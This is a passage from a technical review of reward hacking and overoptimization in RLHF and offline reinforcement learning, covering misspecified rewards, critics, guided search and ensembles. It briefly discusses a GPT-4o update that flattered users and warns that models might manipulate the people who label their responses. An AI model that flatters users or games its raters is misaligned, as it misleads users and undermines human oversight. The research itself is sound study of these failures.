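Detecting a wrong target requires a different kind of judgement, such as an expert's check or a measurement of what later happened to the user. The table also assumes a network that can fit the labels, which the tiny network in Gauthier and colleagues' simulation cannot do.

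Liu and colleagues describe reward hacking as decision-making under a misspecified model, but some of their examples count as estimation error by this test. They mention repetitive, wordy or exaggerated responses that reward models score highly and people judge poorly, so new labels would lower those scores. The flattery of the GPT-4o update is different, because the users who tried the model before release seemed to like it.

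Some theoretical work deals only with estimation error. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) identifies two types of reward hacking caused by statistical fluctuations in preference data, and finds many methods vulnerable to both even when the policy stays close to its starting point. It leaves open how these fluctuations interact with a wrong target. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) examines whether overoptimization on a fixed set of comparisons is unavoidable because the data lack the necessary information, or happens because existing algorithms use the data badly. It cites offline reinforcement learning theory as a reason to suspect the algorithms. Neither answer would help with a wrong target, since even an algorithm that used the data perfectly would learn r∞.

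### A wrong reward without learning error

The experiments by Karwowski and colleagues isolate the effect of a wrong target because their algorithm used the exact proxy reward. True reward still sometimes rose and then fell. This can happen even in a small example where a program meets two situations equally often and chooses between two actions in each. Its choices in the first situation are described by x, which runs from −1 (always the second action) to 1 (always the first), and y does the same for the second situation. The true return is 2x − y, but the proxy is 2x + y, so the proxy favors the wrong action in the second situation. Following the proxy's gradient raises x twice as fast as y.

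| | x | y | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x reaches its limit | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| y reaches its limit | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Initially, the gain in the first situation outweighs the loss in the second. Once x reaches its maximum, any further increase in the proxy lowers the true return.

Karwowski and colleagues generalize this with the occupancy measure, which gives the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state:

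η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(the policy is in state s and takes action a at time t)

The expected return is the sum of η(s, a) · R(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in the occupancy measure η. The possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, which is a square in the example, and its corners correspond to deterministic policies.

Each reward function then corresponds to a direction in this space. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, following the proxy through the interior raises both returns. When the path reaches a side, it has to turn and follow that side, which may lower the true return. This can happen only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that side. In the example, these angles are about 53° and 27°.

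Each turn also makes the proxy rise more slowly per unit of distance, and the slower it rises, the more the true return can fall. So if the two rewards are at most an angle θ apart, the policy should stop when the proxy's slope drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the example, that threshold is 0.8 × 2.24 ≈ 1.79. The slope is 2.24 before the turn and 1 after it, so this rule stops the policy at the peak.

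In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline, but it often stopped too early. The average loss of true reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the type of environment. The rule also requires an upper limit on θ, so developers would have to know roughly how wrong their target is.

A decline occurred in 19.3% of the 30,400 cases. Each run used ten proxies at increasing distances from the true reward, so this figure is not the share of worlds affected. More distant proxies tended to cause larger declines and earlier peaks. The number of states in the world had no significant effect on the size of the decline.

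Gao and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with the opposite setup. They trained their proxies on the gold model's choices, so the target was correct by construction and all the error was estimation error. A developer therefore cannot tell from the shape of the curve alone which kind of error is responsible.

### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that a wrong reward often does not ruin an offline agent, even though it can ruin a policy that has perfect information. They replaced the recorded rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They then trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms and scored them by the true reward.

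The table gives scores for ATAC, a pessimistic actor-critic algorithm. A pessimistic algorithm lowers its value estimates where the data leave them uncertain.

| Robot and source of data | Recorded policy | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, many different policies | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
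| HalfCheetah, mediocre and expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

All three wrong rewards gave better results than the true one on the mediocre Hopper data, but worse results than imitation on the mixed HalfCheetah data.

Li and colleagues attribute the Hopper result to what they call a survival instinct. A pessimistic critic assigns low value to anything outside the data, so the actor learns to stay within the data indefinitely. Suppose every recorded step has a reward of −1, and the critic counts each step after the actor leaves the data as −2. With γ = 0.99, staying in the data forever is worth −100 and leaving at once is worth −200, so the actor stays even though every recorded reward is negative.

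For Hopper, staying in the data means staying upright, because an episode ends when the robot falls. The longest episodes in the mediocre data also have the highest true return, so an agent that learns only to avoid falling also hops well. HalfCheetah's episodes all last 1,000 steps, however well it runs. An agent can stay within its data at any speed, so it needs the reward to learn which speed is best.

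Their theorem applies when the data cover an optimal policy. A sufficiently pessimistic agent then does well if either the rewards are correct or the data have a positive bias, a property Li and colleagues call being doubly robust. Data have a positive bias when policies that stay within them and do well by the recorded reward also do well by the true one. Broader data weaken this second protection because they give the agent more ways to stay within the data. Coverage that reduces estimation error can therefore make a wrong target more harmful, which is probably why wrong rewards reduce performance more on the Hopper data from many policies.

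Two details of the experiment make the result less useful in practice. For each dataset and each wrong reward, Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism that scored best by the true reward, which a developer who had only the wrong reward could not do. They also deleted the steps in which Hopper or Walker2d fell, because otherwise falling would have counted as staying in the data.

Deleting the falls made little difference to ATAC, which then scored 88.1 on the mediocre Hopper data with the true reward. But it badly hurt CQL, which lowers the values of the actor's own actions. CQL scored 81.4 on the original mediocre Walker2d data, 2.0 with zero rewards, and 2.1 with the true rewards but without the falls. The wrong rewards therefore do not explain CQL's collapse.

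The survival result weakens the comparison with RLHF in one respect. An offline agent may score well because of its dataset, so a remedy that raises scores on Hopper may not have fixed the critic. Li and colleagues recommend training agents with wrong rewards as a control, to see how much of the score comes from maximizing the reward.

Part of the protection carries over to language models. If nearly all text close to the reference policy is good, a policy constrained to stay close will produce decent text even with a poor reward model. The improvement over imitation probably does not carry over, because it came from avoiding actions that eventually lead out of the data, and a response in RLHF leads to no later state. A zero reward would not favor any familiar response over another, and a negated reward would favor the worst of them. A language model also gives some probability to almost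 any text, so a support constraint alone rules out very little.

### New labels during training

Premise 4, that nothing corrects the errors during optimization, need not hold in RLHF, because developers can pay people to compare the policy's latest responses. Training the reward model on these comparisons corrects estimation error on the kinds of responses the policy now produces, but it corrects a wrong target only if the people making the new comparisons judge differently from those who made the first set.

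In an appendix, Karwowski and colleagues describe an ideal form of relabeling, which optimizes a proxy until the stopping rule applies, then obtains a more accurate proxy and continues. They prove that this reaches the best policy under the true reward if the proxies converge to that reward. More labels from people with the same bias would not meet this condition, because the proxies would converge to r∞ instead of u.

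Some recent methods update the reward model without new labels. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal numbers the policy computes while processing a response. They found that in the deeper layers, these states are more similar for responses with the same human preference label than for responses with different labels. After each policy update, their method takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt, treats the highest-scoring one as preferred, and trains a small part of the reward model on that pair.

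This is close to bootstrapping, since the reward model's own ranking supplies the label. If a response ranks first because the reward model overrates it, training raises its score further. Huang and colleagues nevertheless report that the method raised win rates by 5.2% to 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a dialogue benchmark, and by 6.3% on summaries. The hidden states may add enough information to outweigh the reinforced errors.

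The theoretical argument is weaker than the results. It bounds the reward model's error by a constant plus a term that grows as the policy's distribution shifts. Using hidden states can shrink the constant but does not change the second term. The method also cannot correct a wrong target, because it adds no new judgements.

*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) also uses self-supervision on the policy's responses to improve a reward model. Its training objective compares responses using a learned value calibrated to the average reward of a group of responses. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other without outside grounding can both settle on the same shortcuts. It describes methods that train the evaluator on the policy's exploits, but these methods still need some way to recognize those exploits.

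The correction by Gauthier and colleagues, which penalizes responses whose scores retraining is likely to lower, uses retraining itself to detect errors. For a reward model trained to match a target U, one small training step on a response changes its score r by about

−η(r − U)|∇r|²

where η is the step size and ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's weights. A score that falls after retraining was therefore probably too high, which can reveal estimation error without a separate measure of quality. But U is whatever the labels measure, so if people consistently overrate flattery, its score will not fall and the method will see nothing wrong.

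### Assigning the failures to Goodhart's variants

The four variants of Goodhart's law describe how a proxy and a goal diverge, so they do not correspond exactly to the two kinds of error. The most plausible assignments are listed below.

| Failure | Kind of error | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| The highest of several noisy estimates is too high | Estimation | Regressional |
| An actor trained on expert data moves to actions the expert never took | Estimation | Extremal |
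| The gold score falls while the proxy score rises | Estimation | Mostly extremal, disputed |
| Padding an answer raises its score | Either | Causal |
| Exact optimization of a wrong reward lowers the true reward | Wrong target | Extremal, disputed |
| GPT-4o flatters its users | Probably wrong target | Causal, disputed |

Padding reflects a wrong target if people prefer the padded answers, and estimation error if only the reward model does. Gao and colleagues point out that in their experiments this causal effect would look the same as the regressional one, so their curves cannot measure it separately.

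Although the actor resembles an attacker on an image classifier, the extremal variant fits better than the adversarial one because the actor has no goal apart from maximizing the critic's estimate.

The falling gold score is harder to classify. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and Gao and colleagues mostly blamed extremal Goodhart. But thick-tailed noise could also explain the decline. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* suggests that with such noise, even a proxy with a 0.99 correlation to the goal may be unsafe for selecting fewer than the top 14% of options. Kwa and colleagues used gradients to search for high-scoring text and found no enormous error, which is some evidence against thick tails in the reward model they tested. Failure on unfamiliar responses therefore remains the better explanation,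 though the gold scores alone do not establish it.

In the experiments with exact optimization, the proxy was not fitted to data, so it never extrapolates. In the two-situation example, it is wrong about the second situation from the start. The relationship between proxy and true return along the policy's path changes from positive to negative when the easy gains run out. This meets the definition of the extremal variant, so an extremal failure does not always come from sparse data.

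The GPT-4o case fits the causal variant. Users' ratings carry some information about helpfulness because helpful answers tend to please people, but flattery pleases people without helping them. The adversarial variant would require the model to have manipulated its raters, and nothing in OpenAI's account shows that it did. Gao and colleagues expected that models might become capable of such manipulation, and warned that their scaling laws might then no longer hold. Relabeling would also become less reliable, since the policy could choose its responses to mislead the people who label them.

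## Token-level value functions in language models

A reward model scores a finished response, but a language model writes that response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many systems therefore also train a critic, a second network that estimates how well an unfinished response will turn out. The harm caused by the critic's errors depends mostly on whether the system uses its estimates to reduce noise in training or to choose what to write.

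### Writing as a series of decisions

In the token-level decision process, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is that text with the token added. The reward is usually zero until the last token, when a reward model or an answer checker scores the whole response, and it is normally undiscounted. V(s) is the expected final score if the model continues from the partial text s, and Q(s, a) is the expected final score if it writes token a first. If a model reaches the right answer in 30% of its continuations from a half-finished proof, V is 0.3 at that point, and a sign error in the next line might lower it to 0.02.

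Language models are an easier setting than medicine or robotics for two reasons. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, so a dataset can't misrepresent the probability of the next state. Researchers can also return to any state, which they can't do with a patient. They can then estimate V there by having the model finish the same partial text many times and averaging the scores.

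### A critic as a baseline

PPO and similar methods sample a response and then raise or lower the probability of each token according to its advantage, which is how much better the result was than expected. With the full final score R, the average update is

E[(R − b(s)) · ∇ log π(a|s)]

where b(s) is a baseline, usually the critic's estimate of V(s). The critic's share of this average is zero, however wrong the critic is:

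E[b(s) · ∇ log π(a|s)] = b(s) · Σ π(a|s) · ∇π(a|s)/π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇ Σ π(a|s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible tokens, whose probabilities always add up to 1.

For example, suppose a model chooses between tokens A and B with equal probability, and a single number θ sets the log-odds of A. Choosing A leads to a score of 1, and choosing B leads to a score of 0. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. With a baseline of 0.5, either choice changes θ by 0.25 (times the step size). With a badly wrong baseline of 3, choosing A changes it by −1 and choosing B by 1.5. The average change is still 0.25, so the critic's error adds no bias, but it adds noise because each update differs from the average by 1.25.

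Developers often accept some bias in return for less noise. Generalized advantage estimation replaces part of the final score with the critic's estimates for later states. For a token chosen in state s₀ and followed by states s₁ to sₙ, the advantage is

λⁿR + (1 − λ)[V(s₁) + λV(s₂) + … + λⁿ⁻¹V(sₙ)] − V(s₀)

At λ = 1, the update uses only the final score and the baseline. Below 1, it also uses the critic's estimates for s₁ and later states. Those states depend on the chosen token, so errors in the estimates do not cancel. Suppose that in the example one more token follows A or B, and the critic correctly gives 1 after A but wrongly gives 2 after B. The average update is then (2λ − 1)/4. It is 0.25 at λ = 1, zero at λ = 0.5 and −0.25 at λ = 0, where training makes the worse token more likely because the critic overestimates its value. This is an example of premise 3, although here the model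 keeps producing new responses whose scores can correct the critic.

Training on long responses is sensitive to the choice of λ. With λ = 0.95, a token 100 places before the end receives only 0.6% of the final score, and the rest of its advantage comes from the critic. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, advise against low values for this reason. But they also tried λ = 0.999888, which leaves the first token of an 8,192-token response with 40% of the final score. On a mixture of reasoning puzzles, with two runs per setting, this gave clearly higher rewards than λ = 1, apparently because the reduction in noise outweighed the small added bias.

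### Training with and without critics in 2026

PPO for RLHF originally used a critic, typically a copy of the language model modified to output a single number. According to Venkatraman and colleagues, reinforcement learning for language models has since shifted towards methods without critics. GRPO, the best known of these methods, samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average score as the baseline. This avoids training a second network and works better than a poorly fitted critic.

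GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, whether the token belongs to a good step or a bad one. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, measured how each token's probability changed in a training step and found that nearly half the tokens' probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the response's advantage. They suggest that updates to tokens common to good and bad responses largely cancel, while tokens specific to good responses still become more likely. When the model completed responses from various points, tokens that training had made more likely led to higher scores than those it had made less likely. Training therefore assigns some credit to individual tokens without a critic, which helps explain why developers could drop it.

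Developers of the largest models publish little about this part of training, so it is hard to say which still use critics. The best recent public evidence comes from smaller models. Venkatraman and two colleagues at Mistral AI trained 4-billion-parameter models with critics at λ = 1. They cite another critic-based method, introduced by Hou and colleagues in 2026 for long agent tasks, that uses extended pretraining and a λ matched to response length. One motive for bringing critics back is speed, because GRPO has to wait for the slowest response in each group, while a critic can provide a baseline for a single response.

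The 4-billion-parameter experiments also show that noise from a poor critic can hurt training. On Sudoku puzzles, where the model filled in one cell per turn, an ordinary critic led to worse results than the group average, even though neither biased the updates. Judging a half-filled grid requires solving much of the puzzle, and a critic that fits poorly early on may slow the rest of training.

Venkatraman and colleagues tested two repairs. The first gives the critic information that the policy can't see, such as the solved Sudoku grid. The updates stay unbiased because the solution doesn't depend on which token the policy picks. This critic gave the best results in all four settings. The second repair mixes the critic's estimate with the average score of the other responses in the group, using a weight fitted to earlier batches. The weight starts entirely on the group average and shifts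 toward the critic as the critic improves. On Sudoku, this recovered much of the lost performance but still did worse than the group average alone.

### A critic as a guide

A critic can also help choose the text. Implicit language Q-learning (Snell et al., 2022) learns from a fixed set of recorded text. It penalizes V more for being below the Q-value of a recorded token than for being above it, which pushes V towards the upper part of those Q-values. The Bellman targets use V of the next state, so training never takes an error-prone maximum over the whole vocabulary. An additional loss lowers the values of tokens absent from the data.

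These precautions protect training, but the method also uses the values when it writes. It starts from a model that imitates the data and multiplies each token's probability by a factor that grows exponentially with Q(s, a) − V(s). Controlled decoding, by Mudgal and colleagues, works similarly but leaves the original language model unchanged. It trains a separate network to predict the final score from a partial response, then either reweights individual tokens,

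π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) · e^(V(s, a)/β)

or samples several blocks of text and keeps the one with the highest value. Here V(s, a) is the value of the text after adding token a.

Errors in a value function directly affect which tokens are chosen when it guides decoding, but not when it serves as a baseline. If β is 0.5, overrating one token by 1 multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4. The reference policy limits the damage, because a token to which it gives almost no probability would need a very large error to become likely. When decoding instead picks the highest-valued block, the reference policy determines which blocks are candidates, but the choice among them depends only on the value estimates.

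### Preference-optimized models as Q-functions

A language model trained with DPO can act as a guide without a separate critic. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from a standard result for rewards combined with a KL penalty. The best policy satisfies

π(a|s) = e^((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β), with V(s) = β log Σ e^(Q(s, a)/β)

A language model computes its token probabilities in the same way, by exponentiating a number for each token (its logit) and dividing by the total, so the logits multiplied by β can serve as Q-values. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every language model is optimal for some token-level reward function in this sense. DPO adjusts the model until that reward function fits the human comparisons.

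The reading also assigns credit to single tokens:

β log(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)) = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

One example takes a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changes the salary offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The model was trained only on comparisons of whole summaries, but its implicit rewards changed mainly at the two errors. This is an illustration, not a systematic test.

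Summing the left-hand side over a partial response cancels the intermediate V terms and leaves the reward so far plus the estimated value of the current state, minus a constant. If the reference policy's log-probabilities count as part of the reward, this sum equals β times the text's log-probability under the trained model. Beam search, a decoding method that repeatedly extends the few most probable partial texts, therefore searches for the highest estimated value.

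Rafailov and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Beam search with five beams raised the model's win rate against human-preferred summaries, as judged by GPT-4, by 10–15% compared with no search. With more beams, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell, although GPT-4 tends to favor long answers. The researchers interpret this as overoptimization of the implicit reward.

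A small error at the end of a summary could cause this. If the model gives the token that ends the text a probability of only 1%, ending lowers the total log-probability as much as adding about 460 tokens at 99% each. Ordinary sampling would still end the text before long, but a wide beam can keep finding highly predictable continuations that score higher than stopping. Beam search programs that divide the total by length favor such continuations even more. The win rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

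DPO also tends to move probability away from the responses in its training data. The implicit reward, averaged over text from the reference policy, equals −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two policies differ. Developers commonly make the reference policy by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so those responses lose probability on average. That probability has to go to other text, which the comparisons provide less information about.

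In *Supervised Optimism Correction*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) also interpret logits as Q-values in models trained only to imitate text. Qwen-2.5-7B solved 85.3% of the school math problems in the GSM8K benchmark when it always took the most probable next token, but 58.7% when it used beam search with five beams. On the harder MATH-500 problems, its accuracy fell from 54.6% to 8.8%. They attribute these drops to inflated Q-values for steps with little training data. A simpler explanation also fits and doesn't depend on interpreting logits as Q-values: the most probable text need not be correct. Beam search does not always reduce accuracy, as it raised that of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 48.7% to 56.1%.

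Their remedy adds a loss during fine-tuning that raises V in states from the demonstrations. Since each logit rises in proportion to its token's probability, this mostly makes the model more confident in tokens it already favors. After fine-tuning on one dataset, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.7% on GSM8K using beam search without this loss and 87.9% with it. With neither the loss nor any search, the model scored 87.3%, so the loss fixed beam search, but using both improved the score by only 0.6 percentage points over using neither.

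### Guided search and repeated sampling

Programs that solve mathematics problems often use a critic to guide a search over steps. At each step, the language model proposes K continuations, the critic scores them, and the program keeps the b highest-scoring ones. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared this search with sampling b complete solutions. As critics, they used an outcome value model, which estimates the probability of reaching the right answer, and a process reward model, which estimates whether each step is correct. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the b solutions is right.

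The table shows the lead of guided search over repeated sampling in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on problems from the MATH benchmark.

| Critic and number of solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) | Level 5, with no such problems in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Outcome value model, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
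| Process reward model, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

Guidance always helped with a single solution and always hurt with 32, even though the search generated eight candidates for every one it kept and so used far more computing power. The outcome value model did worst on the hardest problems when its training data included no similar problems, as premise 2 predicts.

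To find the cause, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution several times and checked whether any completion was right. In 77–89% of the failed searches with the outcome value model, the search had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still succeed. In the remaining failures, the language model had not proposed a workable one. Raising K while keeping b fixed did not help and sometimes lowered coverage.

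Coverage can overstate the benefit of repeated sampling, because a correct solution among the 32 is useful only if someone can recognize it. Assuming they can is reasonable for computer-checked proofs but not for most open questions. The models were also small, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether larger critics would fail less.

### How dead ends win

The lower limit that Joo and Klabjan derived for the risk of following a dead end applies to a search that keeps only one partial solution at a time. Suppose there are M workable candidates and D dead ends, each score has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and no workable candidate leads any dead end by more than Γ before noise. Then for any cutoff c, the risk is at least

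Φ(c/σ)^M · [1 − Φ((Γ + c)/σ)^D]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw is below z. The first factor is the probability that noise lifts no workable candidate by more than c. The second is at least one dead end's chance of getting a lift of more than Γ + c, which is enough to win.

With σ = 1, Γ = 2 and one workable candidate among 16, the risk is at least 20% even with the best choice of c. Adding 48 dead ends raises this lower bound to 39%. If three of the 48 added candidates are workable, the bound instead falls to 7%. More candidates therefore help when the language model often proposes workable steps and can hurt when it rarely does, which matches the results on hard problems.

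The risk also grows with the length of a solution, because a plain search can't return to a candidate it has dropped. If each of 20 steps carries a 5% risk, the search still has a workable candidate at the end at most 36% of the time. Keeping *w* candidates instead of one helps, because *w* dead ends then have to outrank every workable candidate at the same step.

### Changing how the search selects

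The simplest remedy is to rely less on the ranking. Yu and colleagues sampled candidates, favoring those with higher scores, instead of always keeping the top ones. This raised the share of steps at which a workable candidate was kept by about 2 percentage points on GSM8K and by up to 12 on problems of an unfamiliar difficulty. They did not report how this affects a complete search.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025), the same researchers then made the amount of randomness depend on the critic's uncertainty. They gave the critic ten output components that should disagree on unfamiliar text. For each place in the next round, the search draws a random combination of the components and keeps the candidate with the highest value under that combination. A candidate with a mediocre average estimate can therefore survive if the critic is uncertain about it. The results below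 show coverage on GSM8K with Mistral 7B.

| Method | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary guided search | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Uncertainty-aware search | 67.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

The new search is best at eight solutions but only matches repeated sampling at 16. With one solution, the extra randomness lowers its score by 7.6 points.

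Joo and Klabjan address errors that similar candidates have in common. Their maximin search picks the set of candidates that maximizes

sum of scores − B · √(sum of similarities between all pairs)

where similarity runs from 0 to 1, comes from the critic's internal representations, and includes each candidate paired with itself. If the critic's error varies smoothly, so that similar texts have similar errors, the penalty is the most by which the set's total score can be wrong. B sets how large the errors may be. Two identical candidates have a similarity sum of 4 and a penalty of 2B, while two unrelated ones have a sum of 2 and a penalty of about 1.41B. With B = 1, an unrelated candidate therefore replaces a duplicate unless it scores at least 0.59 lower.

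On MATH-500, maximin search solved 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points more problems than ordinary guided search with the same critic, across two small language models and two search sizes. It also beat best-of-n in all four cases, by 0.4 to 4.4 points, while ordinary guided search did worse than best-of-n in three of them. Maximin search added about 0.3% to the running time.

The method only stops near copies of one overrated candidate from filling every place in the search. It does not identify which candidates the critic overrates, and it has no effect when the search keeps a single candidate. It also needs a value for B. When no true scores are available, Joo and Klabjan estimate B from how much the scores vary within a solution. On 100 problems, they added independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. Ordinary guided search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, and maximin search lost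 1.4%. This is encouraging, but they derived the penalty for smooth error, not independent noise.

### Sampling with backtracking

Another remedy lets the program undo its choices. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies guides that sample text in proportion to its probability under the reference policy times a final score. Choosing one token at a time does this perfectly when the values are exact, but if they are slightly wrong, errors can build up over the length of the text.

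In their example, the reference policy writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and any string without a c is acceptable. A correct sampler uses a and b equally often. If the guide overrates every partial string that ends in a by 10%, 52.4% of the sampler's letters are a's. A string of 100 letters then has about two extra a's, which is well within the normal variation of about five. With 10,000 letters, there are 238 extra a's and the normal variation is only about 50, so almost every string has noticeably too many.

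The errors build up because the estimates are inconsistent. The value of a partial string should equal the average value of its extensions, and here it does not. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the error does not grow with length if the guide is the exact value function for some other final score. A DPO-trained model meets this condition because its logits are exact Q-values for some reward. Its values can still be wrong about which responses are good, as a reward model's scores can, but they are consistent from one token to the next. The wide-beam results show that a search can still exploit these mistakes.

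For guides without this property, Rohatgi and colleagues propose a random walk over partial texts. From a text *u*, the walk can add a token to reach *v*, with weight π_ref(v|u) · V(v), or delete the last token, with weight V(u). Overrating a text makes the walk enter it too often but also leave it backward too often, and the two effects balance exactly. Multiplying the weights at each text *u* by π_ref(u) gives the link between *u* and *v* the same weight, π_ref(v) · V(v), in both directions, and such a walk visits each text in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete response has only one link, so the walk visits it in proportion to its reference probability times its final score. Errors in the values of partial texts affect only how long the walk takes to settle into these proportions.

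This guarantee requires the exact final score. If a reward model supplies that score, the walk reproduces the reward model's errors. Without a final score, backtracking still limits how errors grow, but the walk can't converge on the right distribution. The walk is also slow, since the number of steps grows with about the cube of the text's length, or the square with a modification.

The experiments were small. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model that wrote test cases for a Python function, backtracking reduced the error in the distribution of test lengths from 92 to 70 (standard errors 7 and 8) but made no clear difference to the variety of tests. To save time, the program stopped at the first complete response, which can distort the distribution.

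### Selecting less often

Guided search can also work well at larger scale when it makes fewer choices. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter critic on 2.5 million solutions, each labeled by its final result, so the critic's training targets included none of its own estimates. Their search generated text in blocks of 4,096 tokens, kept the higher-scoring of two continuations each time, and chose the final answer by a vote weighted by the critic's scores.

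On four high-school mathematics competitions, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model using critic-guided search and a critic-weighted vote reached 45.7% accuracy with a budget of 256 solutions. An unweighted vote over 256 ordinary solutions reached 39.7%, and a vote weighted by the same critic but without search reached 43.2%. More than half of the gain therefore came from using the critic to weight finished answers. This design leaves little room for exploiting the critic's errors, because the higher of two noisy estimates is too high by only about half a standard deviation, a long solution involves only a few such choices, and one overrated solution can't decide the vote.

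The advantage over an unweighted vote was 5.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter language model but 1.4 for a 14-billion-parameter one. On one of the four competitions, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 59.6% with guidance and 67.0% without it. The larger models also had smaller budgets, so their size may not be the only reason. Size is still a plausible reason, because the critic had learned how often a 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeds from a given point, and a stronger model can recover from positions where the smaller one usually fails.

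## Ensembles of critics and of reward models

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. Yu and colleagues used disagreement inside a critic to keep uncertain candidates in a search. During training, researchers usually do the opposite and lower the score of anything the members disagree about. This protects against errors that only some members make, but not against errors they all share.

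### The lowest of several critics

*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how TD3 and CQL both train more than one critic and use the lowest estimate. Cetin and Celiktutan show in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that with two critics this penalizes disagreement, because the lower estimate equals the mean of the two estimates minus half the distance between them. If the critics estimate 8 and 12, the Bellman target uses 10 − 2 = 8.

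An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, took SAC, which normally has two critics, and increased the number to N. If the estimates for an action are independent Gaussian draws with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest one averages about

m − c(N) · σ, with c(N) = Φ⁻¹((N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian draw stays below with probability p. The multiple c(N) is about 0.6 for two critics, 1.6 for ten and 3.0 for 500. It grows roughly as √(2 log N), as *UNIQ* (2026) notes, just like the largest of N errors.

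Training pulls all the critics towards the same values on recorded actions, so they disagree less about those actions than about untried ones. For example, their estimates might average 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5 for a recorded action, and 12 with a standard deviation of 3 for an untried one.

| Number of critics | Lowest estimate, recorded action | Lowest estimate, untried action |
|---|---|---|
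| 1 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 9.7 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| 500 | 8.5 | 3.0 |

With two critics, the actor still prefers the untried action. With ten, it prefers the recorded one.

Taking the minimum ties the strength of the penalty to the number of critics. Cetin and Celiktutan instead use the average distance between pairs of critics, whose expected size doesn't depend on how many critics there are, and adjust its weight during training. In their online experiments, the critics' bias varied between tasks, stages of training and even random seeds, so they argue that no fixed weight can work.

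An and colleagues tested their method, SAC-N, on 18 D4RL datasets for three simulated robots.

| Method | Average over 18 datasets | Hopper, mediocre policy | HalfCheetah, expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 49.9 | 54.1 | 91.8 |
| SAC with two critics | 16.2 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| CQL | 73.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| SAC-N | 84.5 | 100.3 | 105.2 |

An and colleagues ran CQL themselves to get its scores. CQL's developers had reported 86.6 on the mediocre Hopper data, so the advantage there may be smaller than it looks. Still, the algorithm did far worse than imitation until critics were added, and then did far better. With ten critics on HalfCheetah, the penalty was much larger for random actions than for recorded ones throughout training, as expected if the explanation is correct.

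### Why one dataset needed 500 critics

SAC-N needed five critics or fewer on some datasets but 500 on the mediocre Hopper data. An and colleagues trace this to the critics' slopes. If *a* is a recorded action, critic j's estimate for an action at distance k from it in direction w is roughly

Q_j(a + kw) ≈ Q_j(a) + k · (w · ∇Q_j(a))

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the action. Training makes the values Q_j(a) agree, so the critics can disagree about nearby actions only if their slopes differ. The variance of their estimates is k² times the variance of w · ∇Q_j(a). If the slopes are almost equal in some direction, the actor can move that way with almost no penalty.

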